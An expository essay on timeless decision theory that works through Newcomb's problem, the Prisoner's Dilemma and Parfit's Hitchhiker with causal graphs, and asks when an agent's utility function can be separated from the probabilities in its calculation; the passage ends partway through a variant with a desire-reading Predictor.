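# Timeless decision theory: the utility function and the causal structure in Newcomb-like and multiplayer problems

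## Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and expected utility

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2009 and 2010. Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that picks between actions, in most examples a person) should choose when it is unsure what will follow. In most decision theories, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, works out how probable each outcome is under each available act, and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average. The theories differ in how they calculate the probabilities. Two old puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, show this disagreement clearly.

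### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a number for each outcome that measures how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives an example with ice cream: chocolate has utility 10, vanilla has utility 5, and getting nothing has utility 0. Suppose the agent holds a ticket with a 10% chance of chocolate, and nothing otherwise, and someone offers to swap it for a ticket with a 30% chance of vanilla. The expected utility of a ticket is the average of the utilities, each weighted by its probability. That makes 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 for the chocolate ticket and 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.5 for the vanilla one, so the agent should swap. It should also give up a 90% chance of vanilla, worth 4.5, for a 50% chance of chocolate, worth 5. In general, with u(x) for the utility of outcome x and p(x) for its probability:

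expected utility = Σ u(x) · p(x), summed over all outcomes x

The units of utility are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no choice. Doubling the ice cream numbers and adding 3 gives 3 for nothing, 13 for vanilla and 23 for chocolate. The tickets in the first swap are then worth 5 and 6 instead of 1 and 1.5, and the agent still prefers the vanilla ticket. Changing the relative spacing of the utilities can change choices, even if their order stays the same. If vanilla rises from 5 to 8, a 90% chance of vanilla is worth 7.2, and exchanging it for a 50% chance of chocolate, worth 5, becomes a bad trade.

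Nothing here assumes selfishness. As Yudkowsky points out, an agent with a utility function need not value its own happiness at all, let alone put it above other people's. A parent might give the highest number to the outcome in which the child gets the ice cream. (Real people don't reliably choose by expected utility. The claim, a widely held one, is that a rational agent would.)

### Causal graphs and surgery

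The tickets' probabilities were given, but an agent usually has to work out probabilities from a model of what affects what. A standard tool for this is the causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Yudkowsky takes the method from Judea Pearl's book *Causality* (2000), along with an example about a pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. There is no arrow from season to slipperiness because the season affects slipperiness only through wetness.

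Since each variable responds only to those with arrows into it, the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product of short factors (the upright bar reads "given"):

p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(wet | rain, sprinkler) · p(slippery | wet)

In Yudkowsky's illustrative figures, the chance of summer is 25%, and in summer there is an 80% chance of no rain and a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on. With the sprinkler on and no rain, the pavement is damp 99% of the time, and a damp pavement is slippery 80% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 4.8% chance of a rainless summer day with the sprinkler on and a damp, slippery pavement.

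Finding the pavement wet should change one's estimate of the probability of rain, but making it wet should not. Suppose it is summer, with a 20% chance of rain and a 30% chance that the sprinkler is running. For simplicity, assume the pavement is wet whenever at least one of these is true and dry otherwise. The pavement is then wet 44% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). Someone who sees that it is wet should raise the probability of rain from 20% to about 45% (0.20 ÷ 0.44). Someone who tips a bucket of water over it should leave the probability at 20%, because they have learned nothing about the weather.

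Surgery is the calculation for the case where someone wets the pavement with a bucket of water. One sets the variable to "wet", cuts the arrows into it, and recomputes everything downstream. In the formula, this means deleting the factor p(wet | rain, sprinkler) and substituting "wet" wherever the variable still appears. The probability of slipperiness changes because it lies downstream of the water, while season, rain and sprinkler keep the probabilities they had. The probability of rain is written p(rain | wet) when one sees the wet pavement from the window, and p(rain | do(wet)) when one wets it with the bucket. One can test the difference by pouring water on many pavements and watching the sky, which would soon refute the theory that wet pavements cause rain.

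### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. A being called the Predictor presents an agent with an open box containing 1,000 dollars and a closed box containing either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or both boxes. The Predictor has put the million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. It has already made its prediction and moved on, so the contents can no longer change. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent has seen the Predictor correctly predict a thousand earlier games, in which some players took one box and others took both.

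| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Assume for now that the agent wants money and nothing else, so that dollars can serve as utilities.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would most like to learn it had done. It uses the conditional probability p(outcome | act), which treats the act as evidence, just as it would an observation. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calculates the expected values for an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction. Taking only the closed box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 dollars, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000 dollars, so the agent takes only the closed box.

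Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected physical effects, using p(outcome | do(act)), the probability of an outcome when an intervention sets the act. In the causal graph, the agent's state of mind earlier in the day has arrows to both the Predictor's move and the agent's act. Intervening on the act removes the arrow into it, so the probability q that the closed box is full is the same whatever the agent takes. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 1,000,000 × q, and taking both boxes is worth exactly 1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

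Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without settling it. People who favour taking one box point out that the players who leave the thousand dollars are the ones who get rich. Defenders of taking both reply, in a comparison that *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives, that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying the better seat doesn't make anyone rich. They add that a friend who could see inside the closed box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. Yudkowsky is largely unpersuaded by these replies. He thinks the aim is to leave with the most money, and that a standard of rationality that reliably leaves people with less is flawed.

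EDT also has an awkward case. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum, while the gum itself protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew die of abscesses, against 99% of those who don't. Among everyone else the figures are 8% and 11%, so gum helps either way. But most chewers carry the gene, so deciding to chew is evidence of carrying it. A straightforward application of EDT therefore leads the agent to refuse the gum, while an agent following CDT chews it. Some defenders of EDT answer that an agent who notices its own craving for gum already has that evidence, and may as well chew. One of them, Ellery Eells, developed this defence further and concluded that an agent following EDT would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which again loses the million. Neither theory in its simple form recommends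 both taking one box and chewing the gum.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Instead of a Predictor, the Prisoner's Dilemma has another player with a stake in the result. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. Whatever the other does, each gets off more lightly by confessing, yet both fare worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The usual labels are "cooperate" for staying silent and "defect" for confessing. The later calculations use these utilities, with the row player's first:

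| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Other payoffs would also make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as a player still got the most from defecting alone, then from mutual cooperation, then from mutual defection, and the least from cooperating alone. Defecting brings a player 6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The game is one-shot, so there is no later round in which to reward cooperation or punish defection. Tossing a coin to decide who gets to defect alone would bring each player an average of 3, which is less than the 5 each gets from mutual cooperation.

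The entries in the table are utilities, so they already include whatever each player feels about the other. A prisoner who would be miserable to see the partner go to jail has a different table, and possibly no dilemma. Players with unselfish aims can face the same dilemma if those aims differ and their utilities have the same order as in the table.

An agent following CDT defects, because its choice has no physical effect on the other player's. An agent following EDT may cooperate or defect, depending on how similar the players are. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* considers a partner similar enough that the agent is 80% confident they will both make the same choice. With the utilities above, cooperating then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, so the agent cooperates. The 80% is stipulated, though, and much depends on where such a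 number could come from.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky set out TDT in a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong in July and August 2009, and then in the 2010 paper. The post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes it in one sentence, which is that an agent should choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation it implements. A computation here is a calculation with all its inputs filled in, so it has the same answer wherever anyone carries it out. Two pocket calculators given the same multiplication will show the same result, though neither affects the other. If the Predictor made its forecast by running the agent's own decision computation, an agent following TDT reasons as though its choice determines both the forecast and the act, so it takes only the closed box. It still chews the gum, since no output of its computation could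 alter its genes. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a player running the same computation, it cooperates. LessWrong's reference page *Timeless Decision Theory* now lists TDT as replaced by functional decision theory, which also has the agent choose its computation's output but leaves open whether the agent should first update on what it has observed, a question TDT had answered wrongly.

Yudkowsky stresses that EDT and CDT disagree about probabilities, not about how much the agent wants each outcome. His own formula, in the 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, also multiplies the utility of each outcome by a probability. It therefore seems possible to specify the agent's utilities independently of the graph of what depends on its choice. This works for the ice cream tickets, because a change in the agent's taste doesn't affect the odds. It is less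 clear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other player is also trying to work out what to do and may well start from a guess about what the agent wants.

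## Where the utility function enters the timeless calculation

If the other player acts on a guess about what the agent wants, the agent's utility function could affect the probabilities in its calculation as well as the utilities. A case with one other person, who cares only about the agent's choice, makes it easier to see where this could happen.

### The calculation in six steps

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver will take the traveller to the city, but only if he expects to receive 100 dollars on arrival. Nobody can enforce the payment, the traveller is purely selfish, and paying or refusing has no later consequences. The driver reads people well (Yudkowsky suggests the psychologist Paul Ekman, who studied facial expressions). Suppose he never makes a mistake, and the traveller is now in the city with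 the 100 dollars. An agent following TDT takes six steps to decide whether to pay.

1. List the outcomes and give each a utility. Say that being left in the desert is worth 0, reaching the city and paying 99, and reaching the city and keeping the money 100.
2. Draw the causal graph. The traveller's state of mind in the desert affects both the driver's forecast and what the traveller later does in the city. The forecast determines whether the driver offers a ride.
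3. Add a logical node, which is a variable for the not yet known output of a computation. Here it is the computation by which the traveller decides whether to pay. Arrows run from it to the driver's forecast and to the traveller's act.
4. Fix whatever the traveller knows about the starting state of that computation, including the utilities from step 1 and the traveller's beliefs about the driver.
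5. Do surgery on the logical node, once for each possible output. With the node set to "pay", the driver forecasts payment and offers the ride, and the traveller pays. With the node set to "refuse", the driver forecasts a refusal and drives on.
6. Multiply the probability of each outcome by its utility, add up, and take the output with the highest total. "Pay" is worth 99 and "refuse" is worth 0, so the traveller pays.

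An agent following TDT recomputes everything downstream of the logical node, including things it has already seen. Step 5 may therefore seem strange, because the traveller remembers the ride but still reasons that deciding to refuse would have meant being left in the desert. As *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* points out, this reasoning requires no promise or advance commitment. The traveller need not even have noticed the driver making a forecast, and the forecast only has to be reasonably accurate.

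### The formula

Yudkowsky's 2009 formula puts these steps on one line. In slightly tidier notation, the agent chooses the A that gives the highest value of:

Σ Utility(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe), summed over all outcomes O

| Symbol | Meaning | For the hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| A | A possible output of the computation | "Pay" or "refuse" |
| O | An outcome | Left in the desert, saved and paying, or saved and keeping the money |
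| Utility(O) | How much the agent wants O | 0, 99 or 100 |
| □→ | "If this were so, that would be so" | If the output were "refuse", the driver would leave the traveller behind |
| rest of universe | What the agent takes as given | The driver's skill, the traveller's starting state |

The factor beginning with P is the dependence term, the probability that an outcome would occur if the computation had a certain output. Its value comes from surgery on the logical node.

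"This computation" means the formula itself with everything filled in, not the agent's whole brain. The formula therefore mentions itself, which *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* handles with Gödel's diagonal method, a standard construction in logic. The agent could still get stuck in an endless loop if it needed its own answer to calculate that answer. Yudkowsky thinks surgery prevents this, because the agent assumes each possible output in turn and never has to derive one first. He suggests this may be why people think about decisions in terms of "what if I did this?"

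### Why a logical node is needed

Most of the procedure is Pearl's method for causal graphs. Yudkowsky adds the logical node, and he argues that Pearl's own rules require it. In the 2010 paper, he considers two calculators about to work out 678 × 987. Somebody who hasn't done the multiplication might wonder whether the answer is 669186 or 669168. Suppose this person inspects both machines completely before either display lights up.

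If two variables in a causal graph don't affect each other, they can be correlated only through a common cause, unless one has already observed an effect they share. Knowing the state of every common cause removes the correlation. Yudkowsky's example is a letter that someone copies into two envelopes, sending one to Mars and the other to Venus. A person who never saw the letter can learn about the contents of one envelope by opening the other. A person who read the letter before it was copied may still wonder whether either copy is smudged, but finding a smudge on one gives no information about whether the other has one.

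The calculators don't fit this pattern. Suppose the person thinks each candidate answer is 50% likely. If the two displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance of the first showing 669186 and the second 669168. But the chance is close to zero, because anyone who sees one display knows what the other will show. The person has already inspected every physical thing the machines have in common, so the remaining common factor must be the answer to the multiplication. Yudkowsky gives the answer its own node, with an arrow to each display.

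The new node also behaves like an ordinary cause when the calculators are unreliable, as *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* points out. Suppose three calculators each have a 1% chance of showing the wrong one of the two candidates, and two show 669186 while one shows 669168. If 669186 is correct, one calculator has failed, and if 669168 is correct, two have, so the readings favour 669186 by 99 to 1. One would weigh the readings of three imperfect thermometers in the same room in the same way.

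One can find the answer to a multiplication by thinking, unlike the temperature of a room. The last digits of the factors, 8 and 7, multiply to 56, so the answer must end in 6, which rules out 669168. An agent that is still deciding can't use this shortcut, because the unknown answer is the one it is working out.

Yudkowsky then applies the argument to Newcomb's problem. An agent might have read its own source code and the Predictor's without yet knowing what it will decide. It would still expect the forecast to match its choice, although neither physically affects the other. He concludes that the forecast and the choice must both descend from the unknown output of the agent's computation, and he invites readers to produce a different causal graph that fits the same facts.

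An agent could accept the correlation and still set a different node. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* describes agents that choose among possible states of their own "innards". Such an agent also takes only the closed box, because the Predictor scans its innards and would have filled the box if they led to that choice. But an agent's innards would normally include its utility function, so this agent may be treating what it wants as something to select. TDT fixes what the agent wants at step 4 and varies only the output.

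### What the agent holds fixed

Step 4 makes the utility function evidence, like the craving for gum in the defence of EDT. Yudkowsky says that his formulation of the theory does not cover an agent that cannot observe its own utility function.

One reader objected to the claim that self-inspection removes all the uncertainty, using the version of the problem with cigarettes in place of gum. If everybody wants to smoke and the gene only makes the desire stronger, a smoker could know exactly how much they want a cigarette without knowing whether that desire is strong by other people's standards. The objection is fair, but it doesn't change the recommended act. The gene is upstream of the logical node, so its probability is the same for both possible outputs.

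Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* also discusses Newcomb's problem, gave an example that shows why an agent should not reason upstream from its output to the causes of that output. The agent chooses among numbered actions, each worth its own number. After calculating that action 7 is worth 7, it considers action 6. "I always pick the best action," it reasons, "so if I pick 6, then 6 must be worth at least 7." This contradicts the given value of 6. Surgery avoids the contradiction because the agent sets the output directly and infers nothing about the reasons for it.

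The same inference is sometimes sound. Yudkowsky imagines someone who makes the choice, forgets it, and hears from a trustworthy source that they picked 6. They should conclude that 6 had looked better to them than 7. An agent has to leave this inference out only while choosing.

### Formal separation

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky compares the formulas of EDT and CDT, and TDT's formula has the same shape. Leaving out the "rest of universe" to save space, the agent maximizes one of these sums:

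EDT: Σ Utility(O) · P(O | A)

CDT: Σ Utility(O) · P(O | do(A))

TDT: Σ Utility(O) · P(O | do(output = A))

The hitchhiker's utilities are the same in all three, and only the probability of having reached the city differs:

| | Probability of the city if "pay" | Probability of the city if "refuse" | Expected utility of "pay" | Expected utility of "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
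| CDT | 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| TDT | 1 | 0 | 99 | 0 |

An agent following EDT already knows that it is in the city, so refusing to pay is no longer evidence of a worse outcome. An agent following CDT can't physically affect a ride that is over. Both refuse, and a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky's conclusion that EDT and CDT differ in their probabilities, not their goals, therefore extends to TDT. He also thinks CDT's probabilities are bad forecasts. A CDT agent that has decided to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem still calculates as though the closed box were as likely to be full as it is for the average player.

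In all three formulas, the utility function appears only as a factor multiplying the dependence term, a property we can call formal separation. (Neither this term nor "full separation", defined below, is standard or comes from Yudkowsky.) Formal separation makes an analysis easier to check, because two people who get different answers to the same puzzle can compare their utilities line by line, and then their probabilities, to find where they differ.

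In TDT, we can't assume that the probabilities can be filled in without knowing the utilities, because the dependence term refers to "this computation", and that computation includes the utility function.

### One algorithm, many computations

An algorithm is a template with blanks for its inputs and parameters, and filling in every blank makes it a computation. Long multiplication, for example, is an algorithm that becomes a computation once its inputs are set to 678 and 987. Two calculators may use the same algorithm and show different numbers because their inputs differ.

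TDT's formula is also an algorithm, and the utility function is one of its inputs. Suppose a second traveller hates giving money to strangers so much that reaching the city and paying is worth −10, while being left in the desert is still worth 0 and reaching the city without paying is still worth 100. The formula now gives −10 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse", so this traveller refuses. Both travellers follow TDT and know the same facts about the driver, but their computations differ because their utility functions do, so neither could predict the other by assuming that they will choose alike.

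Two selfish people can run the same computation even though each wants things for a different person. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper shows this with two agents, Mary and Norman, by replacing their names with "I". Mary wants money for Mary, and Norman wants money for Norman. Their utility functions differ when written with names, and may even conflict if both want the same sum of money, but both become "I want money for me" when written with "I". If the rest of their inputs also match after this replacement, Mary and Norman are running the same computation.

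The replacement can also give two people different computations even though they want the same outcomes. Suppose Mary and Norman both want Mary to have the money. They rank every outcome in the same order, but Mary's utility function now contains "money for me" and Norman's contains "money for her". So whether two agents want the same outcomes is a separate question from whether they run the same computation.

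Drescher had doubts about how far an agent should identify with a computation it shares with someone else. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between him and Yudkowsky, his utility function values his own points and gives no weight to Yudkowsky's, but the computation they share favors neither man because it is too abstract to contain either name. He preferred to start from himself as a particular person and reason that if he cooperates, so does Yudkowsky. He believed this was only another way of stating TDT. This version keeps the utilities attached to a person, which makes it harder to mistake running the same computation for wanting the same thing.

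### Full separation

A problem has full separation if the dependence term keeps the same values whichever utility function the agent has. The hitchhiker's problem has full separation because the driver offers a ride if the computation's output is "pay" and doesn't if it is "refuse", both for the first traveller and for the one who hates paying strangers. The two travellers could therefore share one table of probabilities even though they choose differently.

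This changes if the driver doesn't care whether he will be paid. Suppose he reads how much a traveller minds parting with 100 dollars and offers a ride only to those who mind very little. The first traveller loses only one unit of utility by paying, so the driver picks him up whatever the output of his computation. He leaves the second behind in either case. The probability of reaching the city is now 1 for the first traveller and 0 for the second, whether they would pay or refuse. The first traveller should therefore keep the money, since keeping it gives him a utility of 100 and paying gives him 99. The formula looks the same as before, with the utility function as a factor on the left, but filling in the dependence term now requires knowing what the traveller wants.

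In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky limits his claims for TDT to problems in which the agent's payoff depends only on the type of decision it makes, not on any other feature of the algorithm behind it. This includes a driver who predicts whether the agent will pay, but not one who rewards the agent for feeling generous.

The restriction matters more when the other party also follows TDT. In the comments on the same post, Yudkowsky said that such an agent responds to how one's decision depends on its own, not simply to what one decides. He counted this among the theory's open problems.

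### Which computations depend on which

To carry out step 5, an agent has to know which other things would change along with its output. This is easy for exact copies of the agent, but Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that the theory was visibly incomplete for anything else. He had no general way to draw the graph for computations that depend on other computations, are only loosely correlated with them, or reason about them without running them in full. He thought working out the causal structure of the real world was as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence, whereas a philosopher's puzzle supplies the structure in its story. He still claimed to get the right answer on 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen.

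Gary Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that computation A depends on computation B if supposing different outputs for B lets one infer something new about A's output. Ideally, each possible output of B would determine A's output exactly, and where it didn't, probabilities might be needed. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher showed that this definition leads to an absurd result.

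Drescher's counterexample modifies the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In the ordinary transparent version, the Predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing a million dollars in the large box, and puts the million there if the simulated agent takes only that box. In Drescher's version, the Predictor also picks a digit very far along in the decimal expansion of pi. The agent knows the digit's position but can't calculate its value, so it gives zero a probability of 10%. The Predictor puts the million in the large box if either the simulated agent takes only that box or the digit is zero, but not both.

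| | Digit is not zero | Digit is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent takes one box | Box full | Box empty |
| Simulated agent takes both | Box empty | Box full |

The agent now sees the million. If its computation outputs "one box", the simulation also took one box, and since the box is full, the digit can't be zero. If the output is "both boxes", the digit must be zero. The agent can therefore infer whether the digit is zero by supposing an output, so the digit depends on the agent's choice by Yudkowsky's definition. If the agent values a zero at a billion dollars, taking both boxes seems to be an excellent way to get it.

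Nobody can choose a digit of pi. Drescher asks what would happen over many rounds with a different digit each time. The digit is zero in about 10% of rounds whichever choice the agent would make, but the million appears in about 90% of rounds for agents who would take one box and in about 10% for those who would take both.

One reader objected that everyone who sees the million and takes both boxes does turn out to have a zero, and asked why one shouldn't join them. Drescher replied that if the agent had been going to take both boxes, the large box would probably have been empty. The hitchhiker pays for the same reason. The counterexample's mistake is in the dependence term, and no correction to the utilities would fix it.

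Yudkowsky accepted that the example exposed an unfinished part of the theory and offered two possible repairs. He preferred the one that treats mathematical knowledge differently if the agent got it by looking at something physical. The agent connected its choice to the digit only by looking at the box, whose contents depend on both. If the graph has arrows from the choice and from the digit to the box, surgery on the choice changes the box's contents but not the digit.

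Drescher doubted that one can draw this line. If a mathematician reads the result of a proof off the screen of a theorem-proving program, it is unclear whether that is mathematical reasoning or physical observation. The Predictor could also simulate the whole universe and report, as a mathematical fact about the laws of physics and the starting conditions, that the box contains a million. The agent could then face the same problem with its eyes shut.

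Yudkowsky then tried a more specific rule. Once a computation has finished somewhere in the physical world, the agent should treat whatever follows from it there as a physical effect. He admitted that the rule looked ad hoc, but it also dealt with a second puzzle. Suppose a reliable informant tells an agent that it and player X make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and then cooperating would be useless. If the informant ran both and compared the results, then under the rule the agent and X each affect the comparison separately, and surgery on the agent's output doesn't alter the paper. It would be different if the agent had studied its own program and X's and proved that they must agree before knowing what either would do.

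Some readers disagreed with Yudkowsky about the piece of paper. They argued that if the match is certain, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and mutual cooperation is better. Yudkowsky's position seems stronger, since the agent's decision can't change what is written on the paper, and cooperating would only make the informant's statement false.

Drescher's remaining complaint was that the rule is circular. It tells the agent to draw certain arrows for things that depend on its decision, but to do that the agent must already know what depends on its decision, which is what it was supposed to find out. Yudkowsky could only hope that the rule would turn out to be a special case of something more elegant. He has also argued that the difficulty isn't unique to TDT, because an onlooker who knew parts of two players' source code and learned what one of them would do would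 also have to work out what this implied about the other.

The other repair was to map which mathematical facts make other mathematical facts true, so that an agent could calculate what would follow if one of them were different. One commenter objected that in classical logic a single false statement implies every statement, so changing any fact on the map would make the rest useless. Drescher asked why an agent would need the causal graph if it could reliably work out what would follow from a different mathematical fact. It could calculate directly whether it would get a million dollars if its computation chose one box. Wei Dai, another participant, said this was essentially the approach of his updateless theory.

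## Newcomb's problem worked through, with a test for separation

In Newcomb's problem, agents who want different things can work from the same table of probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the Predictor a record of being right 99% of the time. If the output of the agent's computation is "one box", the closed box is 99% likely to be full. If the output is "both boxes", it is 99% likely to be empty. These four numbers are the whole dependence term:

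| Output | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both boxes | 0.01 | 0.99 |

For an agent who values every dollar equally, the sums are:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The agent takes only the closed box, and would do the same with a much worse Predictor. Suppose the Predictor is right with probability p, whichever the agent chooses. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth 1,001,000 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × p. Taking one box is worth more when p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly higher than the 0.5 a Predictor would get by tossing a coin.

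### The same table with other utility functions

Few people would get a thousand times as much out of a million dollars as out of a thousand. A simple model of this makes utility the square root of the number of dollars. A thousand dollars then has a utility of about 31.6, a million has a utility of 1,000, and an extra thousand on top of the million adds only 0.5. With the same table of probabilities, taking one box has an expected utility of 990, and taking both has about 41.3. The predictor accuracy above which taking one box is better rises to about 50.8%, because the guaranteed thousand now matters more relative to the million.

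A different utility function can reverse the choice. Suppose an agent must repay a debt of 1,000 dollars tonight and cares about nothing else, so any amount from 1,000 dollars up has utility 1 and anything less has utility 0. Taking both boxes is certain to cover the debt, while taking one box covers it 99% of the time, so this agent takes both.

| Agent | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Accuracy above which one box is better |
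|---|---|---|---|
| Values every dollar equally | 990,000 | 11,000 | 50.05% |
| Square-root utility | 990 | 41.3 | about 50.8% |
| Needs exactly $1,000 | 0.99 | 1 | none |

In the six steps for the hitchhiker, the new utilities are used in steps 1 and 4. Step 5 gives the same probabilities as before, and only the sum in step 6 changes.

### The bypass test

The debtor will usually find the closed box empty, while the other two agents will usually find it full. An agent's utility function therefore affects what is in the box, but only through the agent's choice. It affects the output of the computation, which affects the forecast, which determines the contents. Surgery on the output removes the link between the utility function and the output. If the debtor's output were set to "one box", the closed box would be 99% likely to be full, as it would be for any other agent.

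The Predictor can be this accurate without running an exact copy of the agent. Yudkowsky compares this to the young Gauss, who used a shortcut to sum the numbers from 1 to 100 and got 5050, the same answer as adding them one by one. The Predictor can similarly ignore details that don't affect the choice, such as the colour of the walls. When a forecast is only probably right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the logical node to the forecast and attaches the error rate to the arrow. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc. He argues that the arrow points this way because changing the agent's computation would change the forecast, while changing the forecast wouldn't change what the agent does.

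This suggests a test for full separation, which isn't in Yudkowsky's paper but follows from the rules of surgery. The test is whether the utility function is connected to the outcome by any route that bypasses the decision. Applying it means adding the utility function to the causal graph, cutting the arrows into the logical node, and checking whether the utility function and the outcome are still connected. The connection might be a direct arrow, as with the driver who offers rides only to travellers who don't mind parting with money, or a common cause, such as a gene that produces both a craving and an illness. If there is neither, everyone can use the same table.

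### Decision-determined problems

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky calls a problem decision-determined if one can describe how the outcome comes about without mentioning anything about the agent except what sort of choice it makes in the decisions it faces. The description may involve chance, so a problem still qualifies if the Predictor fills the box with 90% probability for anyone who would take only that box.

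Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, built for these problems. She lists the possible choices, finds the probabilities of each choice's outcomes, and only then applies her utility function. With a 90% accurate Predictor and utility equal to dollars, she calculates an expected utility of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Her list would be the same for any other agent, so every decision-determined problem passes the bypass test. Yudkowsky intends TDT to make the same choices as Gloria whenever the agent fully understands a problem of this kind.

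Past results alone can't show whether a problem is decision-determined. In one of his examples, vaccine B makes people with one of two genotypes ill for only a day, but by coincidence none of them has ever tried it. Nearly everyone has chosen vaccine A and been ill for a week, and the few who chose B were all ill for a month. Everyone who made the same choice has so far had the same result, which makes A look better, but the choice alone doesn't determine the outcome.

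Newcomb's problem itself only just qualifies. In a footnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick had the Predictor leave the opaque box empty if it predicted that the agent would decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky leaves this clause out. With it, an agent who took one box because of a coin toss would do worse than one who chose it by reasoning.

### Is the problem fair?

Defenders of taking both boxes object that the Predictor rewards irrational people, and might as well pay a million dollars to anyone who believes the sky is green. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, the philosopher James Joyce has a character called Rachel make a careful version of this objection. Rachel took the thousand dollars, and Irene, who refused it, is rich. Rachel explains that the Predictor knew she was the type who takes the money, so a thousand dollars was the most she could get whatever she did. She admits she would have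 been better off as Irene's type, but she thinks this only means she would like to have had Irene's options, not that Irene chose well.

Yudkowsky replies that Rachel needs only to be someone who takes one box, for whatever reason. She doesn't need Irene's genes or theory of rationality. An agent who took one box because of some silly rule about alphabetical order would be just as rich. Rachel treats her type as a fixed fact about her, like a gene, although it consists only of the choice she is making. Yudkowsky and Soares add that punishing agents for their decision procedure is unfair, but punishing them for their predicted actions is not, because agents can choose what they do.

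A defender of CDT could answer that the action follows from the procedure, so an agent that runs CDT has no more control over its action than over its procedure. The Predictor treats everyone who takes both boxes alike, so it isn't singling out CDT, but this appeal to fairness doesn't settle the objection.

Another complaint is that predictions are an artificial side effect of deciding. On this view, a decision is meant to bring about good results through the act itself, and a theory shouldn't have to handle strangers who respond to a decision before it is made. CDT does very well under this restriction, since no agent can beat it on problems where the outcome depends only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky calls these problems action-determined. He replies that people really do respond to what they expect others to do. The driver in the desert might spend 20 dollars on food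 and petrol to earn 100, so he can prefer passengers who will pay without having any opinion about rationality. Yudkowsky concedes that a real driver's guess wouldn't depend on the passenger's choice alone, because some people blush more readily than others.

He also describes a bet that an agent following CDT might accept and lose. Suppose the Predictor has filled the closed box in 63 of the last 100 games, and an agent that takes both boxes can also place a 100-dollar bet that returns 500 dollars if the closed box is full. If the agent hasn't predicted its own choice, it may treat the box as 63% likely to be full and value the bet at 315 dollars. But the Predictor has foreseen that the agent would take both boxes, so the closed box is almost certainly empty. The agent can avoid the loss by working out what it will do before it considers the bet.

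Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this refutes CDT, only that a CDT agent that knew in advance it would face Newcomb's problem would want to become the kind of agent that takes one box. The theories disagree about what would have followed from choices that nobody made, which no experiment can observe. An advocate of CDT can even propose their own experiment, in which something the Predictor didn't foresee pushes the "one box" button for an agent who was about to take both. The agent would get nothing, as CDT implies.

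### A Predictor that reads desires

Now suppose the Predictor measures how much each person wants money and fills the closed box only for those below some cut-off, without considering what anyone will choose. If, in the past, 99% of the people above the cut-off took both boxes and 99% of the people below it took one, the Predictor's record would look just like that of a Predictor that forecasts choices with 99% accuracy.

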